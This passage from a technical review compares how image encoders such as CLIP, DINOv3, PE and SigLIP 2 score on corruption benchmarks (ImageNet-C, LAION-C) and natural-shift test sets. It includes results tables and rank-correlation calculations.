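| Distortion | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 |
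| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Undistorted images | 99.8 | 99.2 |

Most of the test is therefore solvable. Even at level 5, the fine-tuned model correctly classifies 90.0% of the vertical-line images, but only 47.7% of the mosaics, so part of the mosaics' difficulty probably comes from lost information.

The table is also the paper's best support for the exposure argument, although Li and colleagues present it mainly as proof that the task is possible. It shows that training on a distortion can raise accuracy by over 40 points and leave accuracy on clean images almost unchanged. But this training was concentrated on labelled photographs with exactly the distortions in the test. Exposure to blurred and compressed pictures on the web may help much less, because their distortions vary in strength, their captions are loose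 and they make up an unknown share of web images.

### Has exposure helped zero-shot CLIP?

All the CLIP models in Li and colleagues' main results were fine-tuned on labelled ImageNet images after their web training, so they are not zero-shot. This fine-tuning can remove much of CLIP's robustness to natural shifts. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro came closest to a zero-shot test, since they chose from a list of written categories without being fine-tuned for the task. Their training data is private, so nobody outside the companies can tell which distortions it included.

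Whether ImageNet-C counts as nearly solved also depends on this choice of models. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average accuracy of only 25.7% for zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet-C, although the web surely contains blurred and compressed images.

In *Back to Source*, Yang, Chen and Huang (2026) tested a supervised ViT-B/16 trained without web captions. It reached 49.8% at severity level 5, about twice the accuracy of zero-shot CLIP models with the same type of encoder. They describe it as pretrained on the 1,000-class ImageNet set, but its scores on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R suggest that it may also have used ImageNet-21k. It is probably much more accurate than CLIP on clean images too. If its clean accuracy is about 85%, like that of the similar model in LAION-C's results, corruption divides its odds of a correct answer by about 6, compared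 with between 6 and 7 for CLIP. The RoZ results, averaged over all severity levels, were slightly more favourable to CLIP. Neither comparison suggests that web exposure gives CLIP a large advantage.

*Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenCLIP with a ViT-L/14 encoder averages 62.5% accuracy on ImageNet-C at moderate severity (level 3), against 57.6% for a baseline trained on ImageNet. If exposure to corrupted images during training were the main reason for this lead, it should be largest for the corruptions most common online.

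| Corruption, level 3 | ImageNet baseline (%) | OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 49.5 | 65.5 | +16.0 |
| Fog | 59.8 | 69.0 | +9.2 |
| Contrast | 62.7 | 71.8 | +9.1 |
| JPEG compression | 68.6 | 72.8 | +4.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 57.1 | 58.9 | +1.8 |
| Motion blur | 60.2 | 59.9 | −0.3 |
| Pixelation | 70.1 | 69.7 | −0.4 |

The large gain on defocus blur fits the exposure argument, but the small gain on JPEG compression and the lack of any gain on pixelation and motion blur do not, since all three corruptions are common in web images. The two models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show whether the argument is correct.

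Larger training sets seem to help modestly. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models on six kinds of image change, including ImageNet-C, and measured how often initially correct answers became wrong. Ten times as much training data was associated with a failure rate about 3 points lower, and a tenfold increase in model size with a rate about 13 points lower. For a given CLIP encoder, more data almost always helped. But most of the zero-shot CLIP models did worse than the size of their training sets would predict, which Zimmerli and colleagues attribute to the poor quality of web data.

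The most direct test would be to remove blurred, noisy and compressed images from a web collection and retrain CLIP, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did with images similar to the test sketches. LAION-C does not include such an experiment, so exposure to corrupted images during training remains a plausible explanation for some of CLIP's corruption scores, though how much it explains is unknown.

### LAION-C in later work

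LAION-C has not displaced ImageNet-C. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, still treats ImageNet-C and its CIFAR versions as standard tests. Yang and colleagues use both ImageNet-C and LAION-C. They apply LAION-C's distortions at level 3 because the distortions are difficult, and even at that level the unadapted ViT-B/16 reaches only 16.2% accuracy.

Yang and colleagues' results give a practical reason to include unfamiliar distortions. The table compares several adaptation methods on the same network, including their own, DOCO. DOCO learns a small addition to the model's input that makes the features of damaged images more like those of clean ones.

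| Method | ImageNet-C, level 5 (%) | LAION-C, level 3 (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 49.8 | 16.2 | 28.1 | 43.6 | 46.6 |
| Tent | 58.1 | 0.8 | 29.8 | 44.1 | 46.6 |
| EATA | 59.9 | 23.4 | 29.9 | 46.0 | 47.6 |
| DPCore | 61.7 | 24.5 | 29.3 | 46.3 | 49.0 |
| DOCO | 60.6 | 26.3 | 31.7 | 47.4 | 49.5 |

Tent adjusts the model to make its predictions more confident. It gains 8 points on ImageNet-C but fails almost completely on LAION-C, a weakness that ImageNet-C alone would not have shown.

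Li and colleagues present LAION-C as a proxy for unforeseen conditions, but they do not test whether its scores predict accuracy under natural shifts. Yang and colleagues' results for the unadapted network and ten adapted versions allow a rough check. Across these eleven models, mean accuracy on the three natural test sets correlates at 0.58 with LAION-C accuracy and at 0.74 with ImageNet-C accuracy. Eleven versions of one supervised network are far too few to show which benchmark better predicts natural accuracy, especially as their accuracies on the natural sets span only about 4 points. LAION-C accuracy and natural accuracy can also move in opposite directions. With Tent, accuracy collapsed on LAION-C but rose slightly on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R.

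## Do corruption scores and natural test sets rank recent image encoders alike?

Yang and colleagues' eleven networks were all versions of one model, so separately trained encoders give a better test of whether corruption scores and natural accuracy are correlated. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) tested nine openly available encoders on ImageNet-C and the usual natural test sets.

Three of the nine are CLIP-style models: Meta's Perception Encoder (PE), Google DeepMind's SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP, whose image encoder has 17.5 billion parameters. AIMv2 learned to predict both image content and text. DINOv2, DINOv3, Web-DINO and Franca learned from images without captions or labels. AM-RADIO learned to imitate several other encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2.

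The table lists the encoders by mean corruption error (mCE), where lower is better. The other columns give accuracy in per cent. Ranks are in brackets, and tied models share the average of their ranks.

| Encoder | ImageNet | ImageNet-C (mCE) | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4 (3) | 19.6 (1) | 86.9 (2) | 71.3 (3) | 91.1 (3) | 79.0 (2) |
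| PE | 89.3 (1) | 22.7 (2) | 89.0 (1) | 71.9 (1) | 92.2 (1.5) | 80.2 (1) |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 (7) | 24.1 (3) | 81.7 (4) | 65.4 (6) | 81.1 (7) | 66.4 (8) |
| AM-RADIO | 88.0 (4) | 27.1 (4) | 81.3 (6) | 67.1 (4.5) | 83.8 (5) | 68.4 (7) |
| AIMv2 | 87.9 (5.5) | 29.5 (5) | 74.5 (7) | 67.1 (4.5) | 82.3 (6) | 69.0 (6) |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 (2) | 30.0 (6) | 84.6 (3) | 71.8 (2) | 92.2 (1.5) | 78.6 (3) |
| Web-DINO | 85.9 (8) | 31.2 (7) | 71.6 (8) | 64.0 (7.5) | 75.6 (8) | 69.7 (5) |
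| EVA-CLIP | 87.9 (5.5) | 33.0 (8) | 81.6 (5) | 64.0 (7.5) | 85.2 (4) | 71.9 (4) |
| Franca | 84.8 (9) | 40.0 (9) | 56.5 (9) | 49.5 (9) | 67.6 (9) | 54.5 (9) |

### How closely the rankings agree

Siméoni and colleagues do not report rank correlations, but their results are enough to calculate them. Spearman's coefficient for $n$ models is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. For ImageNet-C and ObjectNet, going down the table, the squared differences are 1, 1, 25, 9, 1, 9, 4, 16 and 0. They add up to 66, so

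$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 66}{9 \times 80} = 0.45.$$

The formula is exact only without ties. Where models tie, the values below are ordinary correlations between the ranks.

| Natural test set | Corruption rank, all nine models | Corruption rank, without Franca | ImageNet rank, all nine models | Corruption rank, adjusted for ImageNet rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
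| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.97 | −0.52 |
| ObjectNet | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

The corruption ranking agrees fairly well with the rankings on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNetV2, but only loosely with those on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. With only nine models, the two lower coefficients could easily be due to chance, since two unrelated rankings of nine models would give a coefficient above 0.7 or below −0.7 about one time in twenty. Franca ranks last in every column, which raises all the coefficients.

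Clean ImageNet accuracy predicts how these encoders rank on all five natural test sets, including those of renditions and unusual viewpoints, better than the corruption scores do.

The corruption scores could still add something to clean accuracy. The last column of the table tests this with a partial correlation, which removes the part of the agreement that both rankings share with the ImageNet ranking:

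$$\rho_{CN\cdot I} = \frac{\rho_{CN}-\rho_{CI}\,\rho_{NI}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{CI}^2)(1-\rho_{NI}^2)}}.$$

Here $C$ is the corruption ranking, $N$ is the natural ranking and $I$ is the ImageNet ranking, and $\rho_{CI}$ is 0.63. The adjusted values are positive for three sets and negative for two, but with so few models, none is clearly different from zero. Like effective robustness, the adjustment accounts for clean accuracy, but it uses only ranks and has no separate group of ordinary models as a baseline.

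### Where the rankings disagree

DINOv2 ranks third on corruptions but second to last on ObjectNet. SigLIP 2 ranks sixth on corruptions but third on ObjectNet, where it scores 12.2 points higher than DINOv2.

Models with the same clean accuracy give the fairest comparison. AM-RADIO, AIMv2 and EVA-CLIP are within 0.1 points of each other on ImageNet. On corruptions, AM-RADIO is the best of the three and EVA-CLIP the worst. On ObjectNet the order is reversed, although AM-RADIO and AIMv2 are only 0.6 points apart there. The ranking also differs between two sets of artistic images, with EVA-CLIP first of the three on ImageNet-R and last on ImageNet-Sketch.

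PE and SigLIP 2 are another close pair, differing by 0.2 points or less on ImageNet, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, but PE's mCE is about a quarter lower. AlexNet, the baseline for mCE, gets about 79% of ImageNet-C images wrong. If each model's corruption error is roughly even across the fifteen types, PE gets about 18% wrong and SigLIP 2 about 24%. Both have a clean error of about 11%, so corruption adds about 7 points for PE and 13 for SigLIP 2. These natural test sets barely show that difference, apart from ImageNet-A, where PE leads by 4.4 points.

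PE's training may explain some of its lead. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained PE on images with randomly altered brightness and saturation. Both changes are in ImageNet-C, although saturation does not count towards the mCE. They also trained the model to produce similar features when parts of an image were missing. Adding heavy cropping, mirroring, and the brightness and saturation changes together raised ObjectNet accuracy by 2.4 points. They did not report the effect of each change separately or test any of them on ImageNet-C.

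Training without captions does not explain DINOv2's pattern. DINOv3, Web-DINO and Franca were also trained without captions, but DINOv3 is the best model on corruptions and the second best on ObjectNet, while Web-DINO and Franca are among the three worst on corruptions. DINOv3 improves on DINOv2 by 4.5 points of mCE and by 12.6 points on ObjectNet. It is a much larger model with more training data and a changed training method, so it may do better on both tests because it is a better encoder overall. Size alone does not ensure a good corruption score, since EVA-CLIP is by far the largest of the nine models and ranks eighth on corruptions.

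### Linear probes and large images

Siméoni and colleagues trained a linear probe on ImageNet for each encoder and used that probe on every test set, so none of these results is zero-shot. This let them include image encoders that have no text encoder, but it also changes the scores of those that have one. The table compares the linear-probe results with the zero-shot results that Bolya and colleagues report for PE and SigLIP 2.

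| Test set | PE, zero-shot (%) | PE, linear probe (%) | SigLIP 2, zero-shot (%) | SigLIP 2, linear probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 85.4 | 89.3 | 85.0 | 89.1 |
| ImageNetV2 | 80.2 | 81.6 | 79.8 | 81.6 |
| ImageNet-A | 92.6 | 89.0 | 90.5 | 84.6 |
| ImageNet-R | 96.5 | 92.2 | 96.6 | 92.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 76.5 | 71.9 | 77.4 | 71.8 |
| ObjectNet | 88.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 | 78.6 |

OpenAI's researchers saw the same pattern in 2021 when they fitted a linear probe to CLIP. Accuracy rises on ImageNet and on ImageNetV2, the set most similar to it, and falls on the other sets. The drops on ObjectNet may be exaggerated because the zero-shot test uses only the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, whereas an ImageNet probe has 1,000 possible answers unless the tester restricts them. The number of classes can affect accuracy a great deal. PE's zero-shot accuracy is 88.2% on the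 113 shared classes but 79.0% on all 313 ObjectNet classes. The drops of about 5 points on ImageNet-Sketch are more reliable because that set has all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

ImageNet-C consists of corrupted ImageNet photographs, so training a probe on ImageNet probably raises accuracy on it too. The corruption scores may therefore be higher than the encoders would achieve zero-shot, while the scores on sketches and renditions are lower. It is unclear whether this would change the rankings. On the natural test sets, the three CLIP-style models rank in much the same order with a probe as they do zero-shot, with PE and SigLIP 2 close together and EVA-CLIP behind.

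Image size also complicates the comparison. The encoders use square patches 14 or 16 pixels wide, so Siméoni and colleagues chose an input width of 448 or 512 pixels to give every encoder 1,024 patches. They resized each image until its shorter side was that long, then cropped the central square. The appendix on linear probes does not specify whether they used ImageNet-C's released files, which are only 224 pixels wide, or corrupted larger images. If they used the released files, resizing enlarged the corruption along with the picture, and each patch covered just 7 by 7 of the original pixels. At severity level 5, a pixelation block 4 pixels wide would become 8 or 9 pixels wide. If they corrupted larger images, a blur with a fixed radius would cover a smaller share of the picture and do less harm.

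The choice should affect all nine encoders in similar ways, but it makes their scores hard to compare with those Hendrycks and Dietterich reported for standard-size images. The larger inputs may suit some encoders better than others, though. PE's largest model was trained at up to 448 pixels, the size used in the test. The largest SigLIP 2 model comes in versions for 256 and 384 pixels, both below 512.

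Larger inputs can also help more on natural shifts than on ordinary photographs. In *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025), the 512-pixel version of a smaller SigLIP 2 model has higher zero-shot accuracy than the 224-pixel version, by 3.0 points on ImageNet and 4.2 on ObjectNet. Enlarging a corrupted image stored at 224 pixels adds no detail.

### What developers report

Zero-shot corruption scores would avoid the problems with linear probes, but developers seldom publish them. Tschannen and colleagues' main zero-shot comparison covers ImageNet with both its original and corrected labels, ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. Bolya and colleagues add ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Neither comparison includes ImageNet-C.

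Bolya and colleagues average accuracy on ImageNet and the five natural sets and call the result "robustness". Since ImageNet is one of the six, a better score on clean photographs counts as better robustness. They also used this average to choose their training method. Raising the final image size from 224 to 336 pixels, for instance, improved ImageNet accuracy by 0.5 points and the average by 1.4. A developer who chooses training methods this way selects for natural shifts and could miss a change that makes the model worse on blurred or noisy images.

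The practice has continued in 2026. *TuringViT* (2026) introduces a family of encoders and uses the average over the same six sets as its main robustness metric. Its 24-layer model, pretrained on about a tenth as much data, has a higher average than a "large" SigLIP 2 model. But SigLIP 2 is still ahead on three of the five natural shifts (ObjectNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch). *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026), which presents smaller encoders, tests image understanding only on ImageNet, both zero-shot and by comparing each image with its most similar labelled examples.

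### Other evidence on corruptions

Maharana and colleagues, among others, report zero-shot ImageNet-C results for the first version of SigLIP, but these results cannot be assumed to hold for SigLIP 2, which has a different training method. Research on test-time adaptation also still relies on older models. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, from April 2026, uses CLIP as its baseline on ImageNet-C, and its best method raises average accuracy by only 0.6 points.

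Zimmerli and colleagues compare four CLIP-type encoders, all of the "large" size, on both corruptions and renditions. The figures are failure rates, so lower is better.

| Encoder | ImageNet-C, level 3 (%) | ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| DFN-2B | 19.3 | 9.0 |
| MetaCLIP, full collection | 22.0 | 8.3 |
| MetaCLIP, 400 million images | 25.8 | 9.5 |

The best and worst encoders are the same on both tests, but the middle two swap places. DFN-2B's advantage on corruptions may come partly from its training images. According to Tschannen and colleagues, its developers selected them with a filtering network fine-tuned on ImageNet and two other datasets, which could favour pictures like the photographs underlying ImageNet-C. Four models are too few to test this explanation, and some may not have been zero-shot classifiers.

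The independent evidence on natural shifts is better. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 22 vision-language models, though not on ImageNet-C. SigLIP 2 did best in nearly all the zero-shot classification tests, which included ImageNet-A and photographs of objects with misleading words attached, such as a sticker with the wrong name. This supports its developers' own results, in which it ranked high on the natural sets.

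Jia and colleagues also tested versions of CLIP that other researchers had fine-tuned to resist adversarial perturbations. These models scored 34.2% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on the photographs with misleading labels, both below standard CLIP. This is a recent example of vision-language models whose protection against a synthetic shift did not improve their accuracy on these natural images. Adversarial perturbations are not corruptions, so the result does not show that training on blur or noise would have the same effect.
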